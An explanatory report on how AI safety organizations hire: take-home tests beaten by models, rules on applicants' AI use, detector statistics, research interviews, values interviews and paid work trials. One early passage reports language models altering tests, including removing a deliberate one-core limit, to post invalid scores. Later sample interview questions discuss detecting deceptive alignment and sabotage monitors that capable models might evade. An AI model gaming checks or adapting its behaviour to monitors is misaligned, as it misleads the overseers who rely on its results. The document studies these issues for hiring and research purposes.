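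Newer models have also beaten the 1,487-cycle threshold. The investment firm Paradigm hosts a community leaderboard for the test, not affiliated with Anthropic. Paradigm's *Puzzles* listed 650 players and 11,757 runs in October 2026. Its *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists a score of 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5 in a single four-hour attempt, and 1,378 for Claude Opus 4.8 in three hours. These are individual runs that may not be repeatable, and newer models may have seen solutions in training, since some had been online for months. Even so, a score just under 1,487 is now weak evidence of the submitter's own ability. Anthropic hasn't published the best human score, so it is unclear whether Claude Fable 5 has beaten it.

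Anthropic found that none of the solutions below 1,300 cycles that it received on the first day were valid, because in each case a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. In Anthropic's example, a model spreads the work over several cores, sees no improvement, and then removes the deliberate one-core limit because it mistakes it for a bug. A safety team might learn more from whether a candidate catches an error like this than from the cycle count, since much of the team's work is deciding whether experimental results are real.

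### Whether the replacement has lasted

Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether the puzzles are still too hard for its models. The summary of Hume's post on Anthropic's site, which the company modified on 18 October 2026, still refers to three iterations of the test. That is weak evidence that the puzzles still work, because a company has little reason to announce that its current hiring test has stopped working. Anthropic has released several stronger models since January, including Claude Opus 5. The original test lasted a little over a year and version two only several months, so the puzzles are probably easier for the newest models than they were for Claude Opus 4.5.

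TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that another Anthropic manager, Felix Rieseberg, who has led engineering on the Claude desktop app, removed coding interviews from his own team's hiring in October. He considered them a weak but real predictor until Claude became good at the exercises. He hasn't settled on a replacement, and for now he looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste and careful thinking. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, replied that she would rather watch candidates work with coding agents, because it tells her more about their coding skills.

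## Rules on candidates' use of AI, and how they are enforced

Anthropic and several other alignment organizations ban candidates from using AI in at least some stages of hiring, although Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce. The rules differ between stages because employers want different evidence from each one. In application answers, they look for the applicant's motivation and real experience. In tests and live interviews, many want to see what the candidate can do alone, while others allow or even expect AI use to match the job, where the candidate would use it every day.

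### Anthropic's change of rule

In early 2025, Anthropic asked all applicants not to use AI assistants while applying. Willison (2025) copied the clause from the application form onto his blog on 2 February. Anthropic wanted to "understand your personal interest in Anthropic without mediation through an AI system" and to judge how well applicants communicate unaided. Applicants had to answer "Yes" to confirm that they agreed. Anthropic then asked why they wanted to work there, and told them that great answers were often 200 to 400 words long.

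Two days later, *AI company Anthropic’s ironic warning to job candidates* (Burleigh, 2025) reported that the rule covered every job, including sales and policy roles. In May, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the rule as a way to learn what candidates value, but said the company was open to changing it as AI tools advanced, according to *Anthropic issues ironic warning to job applicants* (Burleigh, 2025).

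Anthropic changed it two months later. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), last updated on 10 July 2025, has a separate rule for each stage:

- **Application:** applicants write the first draft of their résumé and answers, then may use Claude to refine it.
- **Take-homes:** no AI unless the instructions allow it.
- **Preparing for interviews:** Anthropic encourages candidates to research the company and practice with Claude.
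- **Live interviews:** no AI unless Anthropic says otherwise.

Anthropic explains that its staff use Claude every day, so it wants people who work well with AI. Burleigh (2025), in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, offers other possible reasons: the old ban was hard to police, the new rule gets candidates using Anthropic's product, and allowing AI seems fair when the company uses Claude in hiring too.

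If Anthropic changed its rule because the old one was hard to enforce, the new one didn't solve the problem. Detectors can identify generated text fairly well, but nobody at Anthropic can see whether an applicant wrote the first draft. Breaking the new rule probably does less damage than breaking the old one, though. In Anthropic's example of a banned prompt, an applicant asks Claude to write the answers for an AI safety job. Anthropic says it worries about generic text describing experiences the applicant never had, and an interviewer can check whether the experiences are real by asking about them.

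Anthropic's old rule had a different purpose, which was to make sure applicants explained in their own words why they wanted the job. Anthropic has largely given up that protection, since Claude can make a weak reason sound like a good one while "refining" it.

### What other organizations allow

MATS has the strictest published rule. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants may not use language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form explicitly permits it. Mentors who want to see applicants work with models could use this exception. MATS monitors for unpermitted use and may disqualify people who break the rule.

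Google DeepMind lets candidates prepare with AI but asks them not to use it in live interviews or interview tasks unless told otherwise. This rule comes from a company-wide guide, and the safety team may have its own rules.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for its cyber team, treats AI as a useful tool for writing an application, provided that every example is true and comes from the applicant's own experience. Presenting AI-generated ideas or experiences as one's own counts as plagiarism. The institute may withdraw the application, and applicants who already work there can face disciplinary action. Of these organizations' rules, this one comes closest to allowing AI use if the candidate discloses it, because the offense is claiming the material as one's own.

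Coefficient Giving asks applicants to complete its general interest form without AI tools, according to a job board's summary of the form. It doesn't appear to have published a rule on AI use in its work tests.

| Organization | Application text | Tests | Live interviews | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Own draft first, then AI may refine it | No AI unless the instructions allow it | No AI unless told otherwise | July 2025 |
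| Google DeepMind | No rule in the guide | No AI unless told otherwise | No AI unless told otherwise | Undated, late 2025 or later |
| UK AI Security Institute | AI may help, but content must be true and the applicant's own | No rule in the advertisement | No rule in the advertisement | 2026 |
| MATS | No AI-written text unless the form permits it | No AI-written text unless the test permits it | No separate rule | Applications from August 2026 |
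| Coefficient Giving | No AI on the interest form | None apparent | None apparent | Undated, late 2025 or later |
| METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI, GovAI | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | |

The four organizations in the last row set tests or take-homes, and they may well state a rule in the instructions for each one, which would be enough for the people taking it. Rules for work trials are also missing. An employer that wants to know how someone will do the job has little reason to ban the tools they would use in it, and colleagues can watch how the candidate uses them.

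Google is piloting interviews in which candidates for early and mid-career software engineering roles on some US teams use its Gemini model as an assistant, Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* reports. Brian Ong, Google's vice president of recruiting, says the aim is to reflect how its teams now work. The pilot isn't for DeepMind's safety researchers, but according to a podcast description by Arctic Shores, a Google DeepMind recruiter's team asks candidates to use AI during exercises. This is consistent with DeepMind's general ban, which applies "unless told otherwise", but candidates can't tell from the guide which rule they will get.

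A single test can't both reproduce a job done with AI and measure what the candidate can do without it. If the job consists of directing coding agents and checking their output, a test without AI measures the candidate's ability to do it only indirectly. The argument for testing without AI is that people need to understand the work to catch a model's mistakes. This is plausible, but no alignment organization appears to have published evidence on whether scores on tests with or without AI better predict job performance.

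### AI on the employer's side

Many of the same employers use AI in their own hiring. Anthropic uses Claude to write job descriptions, develop interview questions, transcribe interviews and find people to approach, but says it doesn't let Claude make hiring decisions. The AI Security Institute may use AI to summarize applications and help decide which to look at first, but people make every decision. Apollo Research's *Expression of Interest* describes AI tools for screening résumés and matching candidates to jobs, but its recruitment team makes the final decisions.

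Coefficient Giving's 2025 advertisement *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy* tells applicants that AI may help with the first screen and that they can opt out without harming their chances. Coefficient Giving also says its staff read all the answers, and it repeated in 2026 that people review every application.

Applicants sometimes see a double standard when an employer uses AI to sort applications but restricts their use of it. The employer is using AI to save time, though, while an applicant's answers are supposed to be evidence about the applicant. The objection is stronger when a model scores the answers, as one did at MATS, because applicants might use AI to write answers that a model would score highly. This didn't seem to help in the tenth MATS cohort, where the model gave slightly lower composite scores to applicants whose text looked AI-written than to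 other applicants.

### What MATS found with a text detector

MATS ran the written answers from that cohort through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores each text from 0 (human writing) to 1 (high confidence that AI generated it). MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one answer with a score of 0.9 or above. The share depended heavily on what applicants were writing.

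| Text | Answers analyzed | Share scoring 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| First writing sample | 378 | 7.1% |
| Second writing sample | 307 | 11.7% |
| Reasoning question | 1,977 | 21.8% |
| Empirical research, option A | 516 | 38.0% |
| Empirical research, option B | 1,072 | 33.4% |
| Policy and strategy, option A | 116 | 42.2% |
| Policy and strategy, option B | 291 | 44.0% |
| Technical governance, option A | 111 | 51.4% |
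| Technical governance, option B | 236 | 50.8% |

Writing samples were probably flagged least because many applicants had already written them for another purpose. Applicants have more reason to use AI for questions about a particular research area, since those answers take more work and are useless elsewhere. It is less clear why about half of the technical governance answers looked AI-written, compared with about a third of the empirical ones.

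On the reasoning question, which nearly everyone answered, streams later ranked 5.1% of the 430 flagged applicants and 9.7% of the 1,546 whose answers the detector scored 0. This difference is unlikely to be chance (95% interval of about 2 to 7 percentage points), but the detector score was a weak predictor. Across the whole pool, applicants with lower scores were more likely to be ranked, but an applicant's highest score on any answer predicted ranking with an AUC of only 0.574. MATS notes that its score for applicants' theories of change, meaning their accounts of how research would reduce AI risk, predicted ranking about as well.

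These figures can't show that anyone penalized AI use. The flagged applicants were already somewhat weaker before any mentor saw them, with an average composite score of 1.47 against 1.69 for the others. People who generate their answers with AI may also be less interested in the program or have less to say. MATS accepts in its detailed analysis that it can't tell a penalty from weaker applications, but it states in its overview that the signal "is being implicitly penalized", which the evidence doesn't establish.

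The later stage offers a slightly better test. Among 765 empirical applicants who reached the streams, detector scores were almost unrelated to the composite (rank correlation −0.028), but applicants with higher detector scores were still slightly less likely to be ranked (AUC 0.552, interval 0.510 to 0.591). Differences in the composite therefore explain little of this gap. Mentors may have marked down AI-sounding text, or the flagged applicants may have been weaker in ways the composite doesn't measure, such as motivation. MATS could test this by hiding the written answers from mentors for a random half of applications. If flagged applicants did just as badly in that half, the text itself wouldn't be the cause.

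### The candidates marked as cheating

MATS marked 24 people as cheating with AI on its research-taste test. They averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top group, "exceeds expectations" (64.4), and well above the next group (53.2). Streams ranked three of the 24 (12%), the same share as in the lowest group, which averaged 34.6.

Mentors evidently didn't trust these candidates' scores, since they ranked fewer than the 11 or so they would have ranked had they treated them like the rest of the top group. But being marked as a cheat didn't automatically rule a candidate out. Three of the 24 got an offer or a waiting-list place, and at least one stream had invited ten of the 24 to its own test. Some mentors may have had other reasons to want them, or thought the misuse was minor.

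Applicants who used AI scored about as well as the best applicants who apparently didn't, so the score can't distinguish a model's judgment from a strong applicant's. Any cheaters MATS missed are probably concentrated near the top. If MATS caught only half of the cheaters, it missed another 24, who could make up as much as 44% of the 55 people in the top group. MATS gives no estimate of how many it missed.

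### How far to trust a flag

The best independent evidence on detectors comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by the economists Jabarian and Imas. They tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source one on a large collection of texts of different kinds and lengths, written by people and by several AI models. The commercial detectors did better than the open-source one. Pangram wrongly flagged almost no human writing and missed almost no AI text, even in passages of 50 words or fewer and after "humanizer" tools had tried to disguise the text. It was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy.

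If Pangram's false positive rate is also 0.5% on job applications, few of MATS's flags are mistakes. Pangram flagged 430 of the 1,977 answers to the reasoning question, and at that rate at most ten of those flags would be wrong.

The same error rate would matter much more where few people cheat. Suppose an employer sets a clear rule for a take-home, 2% of candidates break it, and the detector catches them all. Among 1,000 candidates, it would flag 20 who broke the rule and about five who didn't, so a fifth of those flagged would be innocent. That share rises as fewer candidates break the rule, so an employer whose rule works well can rely less on a flag alone.

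The chance of wrongly flagging an applicant also rises with each answer an employer checks. MATS analyzed about 2.4 texts per applicant and counted anyone with at least one high score. A false positive rate of 0.5% per text becomes about 1.2% per applicant, if errors on different texts are independent. If the rate per text were 5% for some group of writers, about one in nine honest applicants in that group would be flagged.

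MATS worries most about non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT or Grammarly to edit their own writing. Whether flagging them is an error depends on the rule. Anthropic lets applicants polish their own drafts with Claude, so flagging an applicant for that would be an error. MATS now bars models from writing any part of an application, so an applicant who has one rewrite a paragraph probably breaks the rule, even if all the ideas are their own. Jabarian and Imas warn that detectors may struggle to distinguish permitted uses, such as correcting grammar, from others.

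Employers can measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing by running it on text known to be written by people, such as applications from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. MATS, which was already selecting fellows by then, would need about 600 such texts with none flagged to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, and it should check non-native writers separately. The test wouldn't cover people who use AI only for editing, and the detector's performance could change as newer models write differently.

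### Supervision and follow-up questions

Another way to enforce a ban is to watch the candidate. Coefficient Giving and METR can do this at their late in-person stages. Supervising every early-stage candidate in person would cost too much, and the travel would put off some good applicants. Live interviews by video, the format of most live interviews at Google DeepMind, are also hard to police because a candidate can read a model's suggestions from a second screen.

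The video formats that Coefficient Giving is trying offer less protection against AI use, because a candidate can read a generated script to the camera. A recorded answer probably shows more about how the candidate speaks than about who came up with the answer.

Follow-up questions are an easier check. An interviewer can ask why the candidate chose one experiment over another, what they tried first, or what would change their recommendation. Someone who let a model do everything will often struggle to answer, while someone who used AI only for editing shouldn't. The questions also test whether the candidate understands the work, which is what employers care about, so they are useful even when the rules allow AI.

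Whether employers can speak to every flagged candidate depends on how many there are. A 15-minute call with each of the 772 flagged MATS applicants would have taken 193 hours, while calls with the 24 people marked as cheating on the taste test would have taken six. Employers can therefore reasonably use detectors as one weak signal among many for the first screen, and speak to people before accusing them of breaking the rules on a test.

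### What written answers can still show

Before language models, a clear, well-informed answer took effort, so it was some evidence of ability and interest. Now someone with little interest can produce one in a minute. Employers can't rely on readers to spot AI-written answers. According to Burleigh, about 74% of hiring managers in a 2024 CV Genius survey said they could tell when an applicant had used AI, but that figure measures their confidence, not their accuracy.

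When applicants can use AI to write their answers, specific facts are better evidence than fluent writing. It is hard to honestly describe a failed experiment, including which number first looked wrong and what happened next, without having run it. An applicant can still invent these facts, but an interviewer can ask for details. Both Anthropic and the AI Security Institute now concentrate on whether the experience in an application is real, which seems sensible. Answers about motivation are harder to check because they can be compared only with the applicant's past choices.

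AI-written text provides some evidence about an applicant's interest, though weak, because most people still don't submit it. On the MATS reasoning question, 78% of answers scored 0 for AI-written text. If nearly everyone used a model, a flag would do little to identify interested applicants, and penalizing AI use would leave very few of them.

### Bans that are hard to enforce, and penalties nobody announced

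Critics argue that bans put honest applicants at a disadvantage to those who break the rule. On the research-taste test, the group just below "meets expectations" averaged 46, and streams ranked 21% of them. An applicant at that level who used AI undetected could expect a score around 64, and streams ranked 47% of the top group. Allowing AI removes this unfairness, but it raises the minimum score to whatever the model can achieve, as it did on Hume's test.

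Defenders can reply that some people obey a clear rule even if nobody checks. They can add that an applicant who promises not to use AI and then does gives the employer good reason for doubt, because safety research depends on colleagues who report results honestly even when they could get away with dishonesty. Applications to MATS under its explicit ban closed in September 2026, so it can probably already measure part of the deterrent effect by comparing the share flagged with the 37% flagged in the tenth cohort.

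A ban on AI makes most sense where the employer can follow up and AI use would make the test useless. For a 300-word motivation answer, an unenforced ban mostly selects for people willing to follow it. That might have some value, but it is a poor reason to reject someone because an AI detector flagged their answer.

Unannounced penalties are harder to defend. If applicants don't know the rule, a flag shows only that they used a common tool, and it may count against newcomers who haven't heard what reviewers dislike. Pangram coped well with humanizers, so the risk that applicants will disguise their text isn't a very persuasive reason to keep its use secret. Marking down a vague answer is easier to defend, since reviewers are judging its quality and would do the same if a person had written it.

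In its own analysis, MATS recommended a more explicit policy to deter AI use and be fairer to applicants. Its current rule warns applicants that MATS monitors for AI use and may disqualify them, but doesn't specify what evidence is sufficient or whether they can respond to an accusation. These details would matter most to applicants who wrote everything themselves but were flagged anyway.

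## Research interviews

Candidates who pass the tests usually go on to interviews with the people they would work with. In a research interview, they design experiments, criticize claims or defend past work aloud. The interviewer can change the problem partway through or ask for reasons, which isn't possible in a written test. OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes four to six hours of final interviews with four to six people, and Apollo Research's *We're hiring* describes a process that typically includes three one-hour interviews based on the organization's work.

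Yong and Joseph write that AI safety interviews are less standardized than software engineering ones. Some organizations spend one or two rounds on safety, while others spend the whole process on it, and teams within one organization often differ. The questions still fall into a few types. No alignment organization appears to have published a scoring guide for these questions, so the evidence on scoring comes from preparation advice, job advertisements and candidates' accounts.

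### Designing an experiment aloud

In a research brainstorm, the interviewer poses an open-ended problem, which may have no correct answer, and watches how the candidate breaks it down and limits its scope. Yong and Joseph suggest that a strong candidate restates the question, identifies what they would need to know first, proposes a concrete first step and says what they are unsure of. A weak candidate recites correct concepts without showing their own thinking.

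One of their sample questions is "How would you design an evaluation to detect deceptive alignment?" A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training and testing because it expects this to let it pursue other goals later. The two answers below are invented examples.

A weak candidate says that deceptive alignment is hard to detect because the model may know it is being tested. They suggest using interpretability to look for deception inside the model, monitoring its written reasoning, attacking it with adversarial prompts and setting up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. This answer is reasonable and shows that the candidate has read about the subject, but it doesn't show whether they could run any of these experiments or tell a good result from a bad one.

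A stronger candidate narrows the question first. Nobody can observe a model's goals directly, so they propose to test for one symptom, which is worse behavior when the model believes nobody is watching. They would need to know whether the model can tell tests from real use, because otherwise they couldn't interpret good behavior. For a first experiment, they would give the model a programming task that it can pass by cheating. One version of the instructions mentions that a person will review the logs, and the other mentions that logging is off. They guess that they would need a few hundred runs of each version to detect a rise in cheating from 2% to 6%. (The usual formula gives about 370 for an 80% chance of detecting it.)

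Then they explain the experiment's limits. Mentioning a reviewer might only remind the model of the rules, so a difference between the versions wouldn't prove that the model has hidden goals. To check whether the method can catch anything, they would train a second model to cheat only when logging is off and run the same test on it.

The interviewer might then ask what happens if the model identifies both versions as tests. A weak candidate names another technique, while a strong one explains that a finding of no difference would then mean nothing and suggests building the tasks from records of real use, so that the model is less likely to identify them as tests.

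If an interviewer gives up to two points for each of Yong and Joseph's four elements, the weak answer gets about one point out of eight and the strong answer gets seven or eight. If the interviewer instead gave a point for each relevant concept, the weak answer could easily score higher. Interviewers who score on a general impression may do something similar.

Anthropic's job posting for its 2025 AI safety fellowship lists a 15-minute brainstorm with a team lead from its Alignment Science group. An anonymous applicant describes that round in *AI Safety Fellow Interview Experience*, published by Exponent, a company that sells interview preparation. The question was how to align a model with its intended objectives and prevent harmful behavior. An email beforehand had said there was no right answer, and the interviewer gave almost no feedback, so the applicant couldn't tell whether to continue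 with an idea or drop it. In Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025), another applicant reports an email listing the same 15-minute round.

An interviewer who stays silent avoids helping some candidates more than others, but loses the main advantage of a live conversation, which is seeing how the candidate handles an objection. A silent 15-minute brainstorm is close to a short written test, except that candidates are more nervous.

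### Research taste and criticism

Interviewers ask directly about research taste, such as by asking which alignment problems are most neglected or what the candidate would work on if they joined. Yong and Joseph advise preparing one or two research directions that the candidate can defend from first principles. The interviewer then argues against these directions, often to evaluate whether the candidate can tell good arguments from poor ones. A good candidate changes their position only in response to a good argument.

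A candidate's response to an interviewer's objection is hard to score fairly, because the interviewer probably finds the objection convincing. A candidate who correctly rejects it may look stubborn. One remedy is to prepare two objections, one that colleagues agree is right and one that they agree is wrong, and use both with every candidate. Yong and Joseph also warn that interviewers may be judging how closely a candidate's interests match the team's current direction, which is useful to know but isn't the same as good judgment.

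Their guide doesn't treat criticism of someone else's paper as a separate type of question, but some jobs clearly require that skill. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026) advertises work on keeping tests of AI models reliable, including reviewing companies' safety claims. Research scientists must be able to identify flawed arguments and "poke holes in safety claims", and the selection process includes a research interview.

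In an invented example, the interviewer shows the candidate a claim that a monitor catches 95% of a model's attempts at sabotage. The candidate should ask how many attempts there were. If the monitor caught 19 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. The candidate should also ask how often the monitor flags harmless actions, and whether the people who designed the attacks knew how it worked. The last question matters most, because a capable model might adapt to the monitor. A good scoring guide gives more credit for noticing that the attacks may not have been adapted to the monitor, and proposing a test of this, than for listing ten minor problems.

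### Defending past work

Most candidates also have to present one of their own projects. Yong and Joseph tell them to be ready to explain and criticize their design decisions, assumptions and surprising results, and to describe the next experiment they would run. These questions also help interviewers distinguish candidates who ran a paper's experiments from coauthors who only edited the text, because those who ran them can usually say which settings they tried first and why those failed.

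The format favors people who already have a good project to talk about. The process in the Anthropic posting partly solved this by giving finalists a five-hour research take-home and then spending 30 minutes reviewing it with them. They all had recent work to defend that was done under the same conditions. The email described on Glassdoor in September 2025 lists a second coding interview and no take-home, so Anthropic may have dropped this step soon after the posting.

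### Technical discussions

Questions about machine learning are easier to score because many have right answers. An interviewer might describe a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests after retraining, up from 80%, and ask whether this is an improvement. The candidate should ask how often the model now refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would score 100%.

Other technical interviews involve code. In the Anthropic fellowship interview described on Exponent, the applicant had 55 minutes to complete two functions that turn a language model's output into the required form. The applicant worked in a notebook that already contained 20 to 30 lines of code and couldn't use a language model. Anthropic's *Join the team making AI safe*, a 2025 careers page, says interviewers are very interested in how candidates think through a problem and weigh possible approaches,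 and also expect them to write, run and debug a solution.

Google DeepMind's safety team allows unlimited use of coding agents in all its engineering interviews and expects most candidates who choose not to use them to fail. This differs from the default in the company-wide guide. The team mostly wants to know how productive someone will be with strong agents, while Anthropic's interview measured what the applicant understood without help.

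### Structured interviews and free conversation

Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same planned questions, predict job performance about twice as well as unstructured ones. Google says in its public hiring guide that structured interviews also reduce differences between demographic groups, and it recommends training interviewers to score consistently.

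*My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account, describes interviews for the sixth MATS cohort, in summer 2024, as mostly free conversation. Twelve of the 40 mentors invited the applicant to interview and five accepted them, which the applicant later learned was unusual. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and one lasted 75. Mentors most often asked for ideas about a specific question they planned to study, then asked follow-up questions to make the ideas more concrete. Career plans and logistics came up more often than technical questions about machine learning. Some mentors asked nothing and only offered to answer questions.

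The applicant concluded that brainstorming good research ideas was a major part of these interviews, and regretted spending so much time on the details of past papers by the mentors, some of whom had moved on to unrelated topics. On the applicant's résumé, the mentors were most interested in a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from models and work at METR on testing what models can do autonomously. This is one unusually successful applicant's account, written quickly, and MATS has since centralized its selection.

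Mentors can reasonably talk freely with someone they will supervise closely on a particular project, but this makes candidates harder to compare. One type of invitation the applicant describes comes from a mentor interviewing nine people out of 200 for a single place. If interview scores follow a bell curve, the best of nine scores about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. That person should later perform about 0.6 standard deviations above the group's average if the interviews are structured (average validity 0.42), and about 0.3 above it if they are unstructured (average validity 0.19). The real gains are probably smaller because the nine had already passed a screen, but structuring the interviews would still roughly double the gain.

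A research brainstorm is harder to plan than a quiz because each candidate takes the problem in a different direction. An interviewer can still ask every candidate the same opening question, score them on the same points, and vary only the follow-up questions.

The published evidence rarely shows whether organizations do this.

| Organization | Interviews | Evidence on structure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Research, behavioral and senior leadership interviews | A candidate reports numerical scores |
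| Anthropic, fellowship | 15-minute brainstorm and coding interviews | Same listed rounds for finalists, no published scoring |
| OpenAI | Four to six hours with four to six people | Aims for a consistent process, but assessment formats vary by team |
| Apollo Research | Three one-hour interviews, then one with leadership | Same listed stages, no published scoring |
| Google DeepMind's safety team | Short screening interview, about four more, then team matching | No published scoring |
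| MATS, sixth cohort | Usually 15 to 30 minutes with each mentor | Mentors chose their own topics |

The clearest sign of formal scoring comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In Glassdoor's *AI Security Institute Interview Questions*, a candidate who seems to have applied for an operations job complains that the only feedback was a set of ratings from 1 to 7. That matches the seven-point scale in the UK government's *Application of Success Profiles during HR Director recruitment*, which tells panel members to score each question independently before agreeing on an overall score. The institute's research interviews probably work the same way, but this isn't certain because the guidance is for a different kind of job.

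### Values and views on AI risk

Safety organizations also ask candidates why they want the job. Apollo Research covers mission alignment in its 30-minute screening call and again in the final interview. Google DeepMind's safety team wants people who accept that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, though its members disagree significantly about the details and the best plan.

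Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview on values, worldview and ethical dilemmas, and failing it all but ends an application, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which cites Bloomberg Businessweek. Candidates told Bloomberg that it felt more like therapy than an interview.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a nominated employee conducts the interview, using suggested questions but no full script. Candidates describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. Two former employees said the question wasn't previously part of the process, while posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that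 candidates were asked it in 2025.

One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly answered that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Axios doesn't report whether the candidate got an offer. The account illustrates the main objection to such questions, that they may reward agreement more than understanding.

This objection applies especially to the stock question, because everyone can guess the preferred answer. Suppose half of the candidates would really accept the loss, and 70% of the others say they would. A "yes" then raises the probability that a candidate would accept the loss only from 50% to 59%. Everyone who says "no" is telling the truth. Rejecting people for that answer would be a bad policy for a safety team at Anthropic, because it would exclude the 15% of candidates who were candid about an unwelcome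 view.

Employers still have good reason to ask about values. Someone who joins mainly for the equity may resist a costly decision to delay a product, and employers have few other ways to learn this about a candidate. Google DeepMind's safety team says a shared mission lets its members coordinate in ways other teams struggle to. Anthropic reportedly expects candidates to think critically about the company, so well-argued disagreement should help them if interviewers apply that standard.

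Whether such an interview tests understanding or conformity depends largely on what the interviewer scores. Asking for the best argument against the candidate's own view tests understanding, because a skeptic and a believer can both do it well. A question with a debatable premise also tests understanding. The candidate on Glassdoor was asked how the media plays a role in exaggerating the threats of AI, and a person could reasonably dispute that it does. The moral quandary question concerns something that happened, so the interviewer can ask for details.

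Selecting candidates who believe AI is dangerous carries an extra risk for organizations that measure that danger. Apollo Research wants staff who are motivated by the danger of models scheming against their developers, but who also stay open to alternative explanations and avoid "overfitting to a preferred conclusion". A team of only worried people may find it harder to stay open, and interviewers would make the problem worse if they treated skepticism about scheming as a lack of motivation.

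### Nerves, fluency and similarity

Nerves can spoil a research interview just as easily as a live coding interview. Few research jobs require someone to solve a new problem in 15 minutes while being watched, so an interview that penalizes nerves mostly adds noise. Imbue offers a take-home alternative for candidates who consistently underperform in live interviews. Anthropic asks candidates who need accommodations to tell their recruiter early. Some mentors in the sixth MATS cohort told applicants in advance what they wanted to discuss or what to read. Neel Nanda chose his MATS fellows mainly on a work task, without interviews. OpenAI, by contrast, designs its final interviews to stretch candidates beyond their comfort zone, which may show how they handle difficulty but probably loses it some nervous candidates.

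Interviewers can also mistake fluency for insight, and knowing the field's vocabulary helps in interviews as well as in written answers. Candidates can become more fluent through private coaching. Those who pay for it spend $4,600 on average, and The Decoder reports that current OpenAI and Anthropic employees anonymously provide some of it. Follow-up questions help interviewers detect rehearsed answers, which usually cover only the expected objections. Google DeepMind's safety team says it designed its screening interview not to reward a lot of practice.

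At Imbue, the candidate and a senior member of staff choose a problem that neither has seen before and spend 90 minutes trying to solve it together. The interviewer can't look for a memorized solution, and the session resembles real collaboration. But every candidate gets a different problem, so the scores are hard to compare. An employer could make them easier to compare, while keeping most of both advantages, by writing a new question for each hiring round and asking it of every candidate.

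The third weakness is that interviewers tend to like people who resemble them. This is a particular risk in a small field where candidates and interviewers have often read the same essays, especially in a final conversation about cultural fit. Epoch AI first filters candidates on anonymized answers before looking at CVs, but a live interviewer knows who the candidate is. Set questions, set scoring criteria and several interviewers reduce this bias.

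If two interviewers' scores for the same candidates correlate at 0.4, the formula for averaging graders gives one interviewer's score a reliability of 0.4 and the average of five about 0.77. The gain depends on the interviewers scoring separately, as the UK government guidance requires. If they discuss the candidate first, the most confident person can sway the others. Separate scoring won't remove a preference that all five share, which is a good reason to include someone from outside the team.

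## Paid work trials and fellowships used as trials

An interviewer watches a candidate work for about an hour, usually on a problem the interviewer chose. Some alignment organizations therefore end their hiring process by paying a few candidates to work with the team for two days to two weeks. Fellowships lasting several months can serve the same purpose, because the host sees how people work before deciding whether to hire them.

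### How a work trial runs

METR and FAR.AI hold the trial at the end, after tests and interviews have removed most candidates. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that informs policymakers about AI risks, advertised an engineering lead role with only a CV, a cover letter and one interview before the trial. Imbue speaks to references after the trial, so it can choose whom to ask based on what it learned.

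The employer can take a task from the team's own list or give every candidate the same prepared one. A real task is closer to the job, but candidates who did different tasks are hard to compare. Open Philanthropy used both in its three-month trial in 2018. According to Muehlhauser, nearly all 12 participants evaluated the likely impact of the funder's farm animal welfare program, and each also did at least one project suited to their likely specialty. PIBBSS, which does AI safety research and supports new research agendas, announced trials that would be harder to compare because they would vary with each person's interests and availability (Ammann, 2024, *PIBBSS is hiring in a variety of roles*).

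Candidates also need access to the team's code and data. A nonprofit working with openly available models can provide this fairly easily, but a company that builds its own models will be much more reluctant to show unreleased systems to someone it may turn down a week later. Fellows seem to have the same difficulty, since MATS concluded from its interviews with hiring managers that training programs should give people access to production codebases.

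No alignment organization appears to have published a guide to running a trial. In an invented example of what one might involve, a nonprofit's monitor checks an AI agent's actions for sabotage. The monitor misses 10 of 100 attempts in short records and 30 of 100 in long ones, and the candidate has five days to find out why.

One candidate asks on the first day how the team stores the records and learns that the software cuts them off at a fixed length, so the monitor never sees the end of the long ones. She fixes this, reruns the test, and spends the remaining time on the attempts the monitor still misses. Another candidate assumes that the monitor's instructions are at fault and spends three days rewriting them. He reduces the misses from 30 to 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and reports it as an improvement.

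The supervisor should take notes, ideally every day, on what candidates ask, how much help they get and when they abandon an idea, because a good final presentation can make people forget a confused first week. Candidates hand over code and a short write-up, which a colleague who hasn't worked with them can judge separately. At Imbue, the team discusses the trial and tries to reply to the candidate within one business day. Members of Open Philanthropy's hiring committee didn't agree on every lesson of the 2018 hiring round.

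### Pay, length and the chance of an offer

| Organization | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About two days, in person | Paid, plus travel and lodging |
| FAR.AI, research engineer | Up to one week | Paid |
| FAR.AI, senior research engineer | One to two weeks | Paid |
| Palisade Research | One to two weeks | Paid |
| Open Philanthropy, 2018 | Three months, in person | Salary, health insurance and help with housing |

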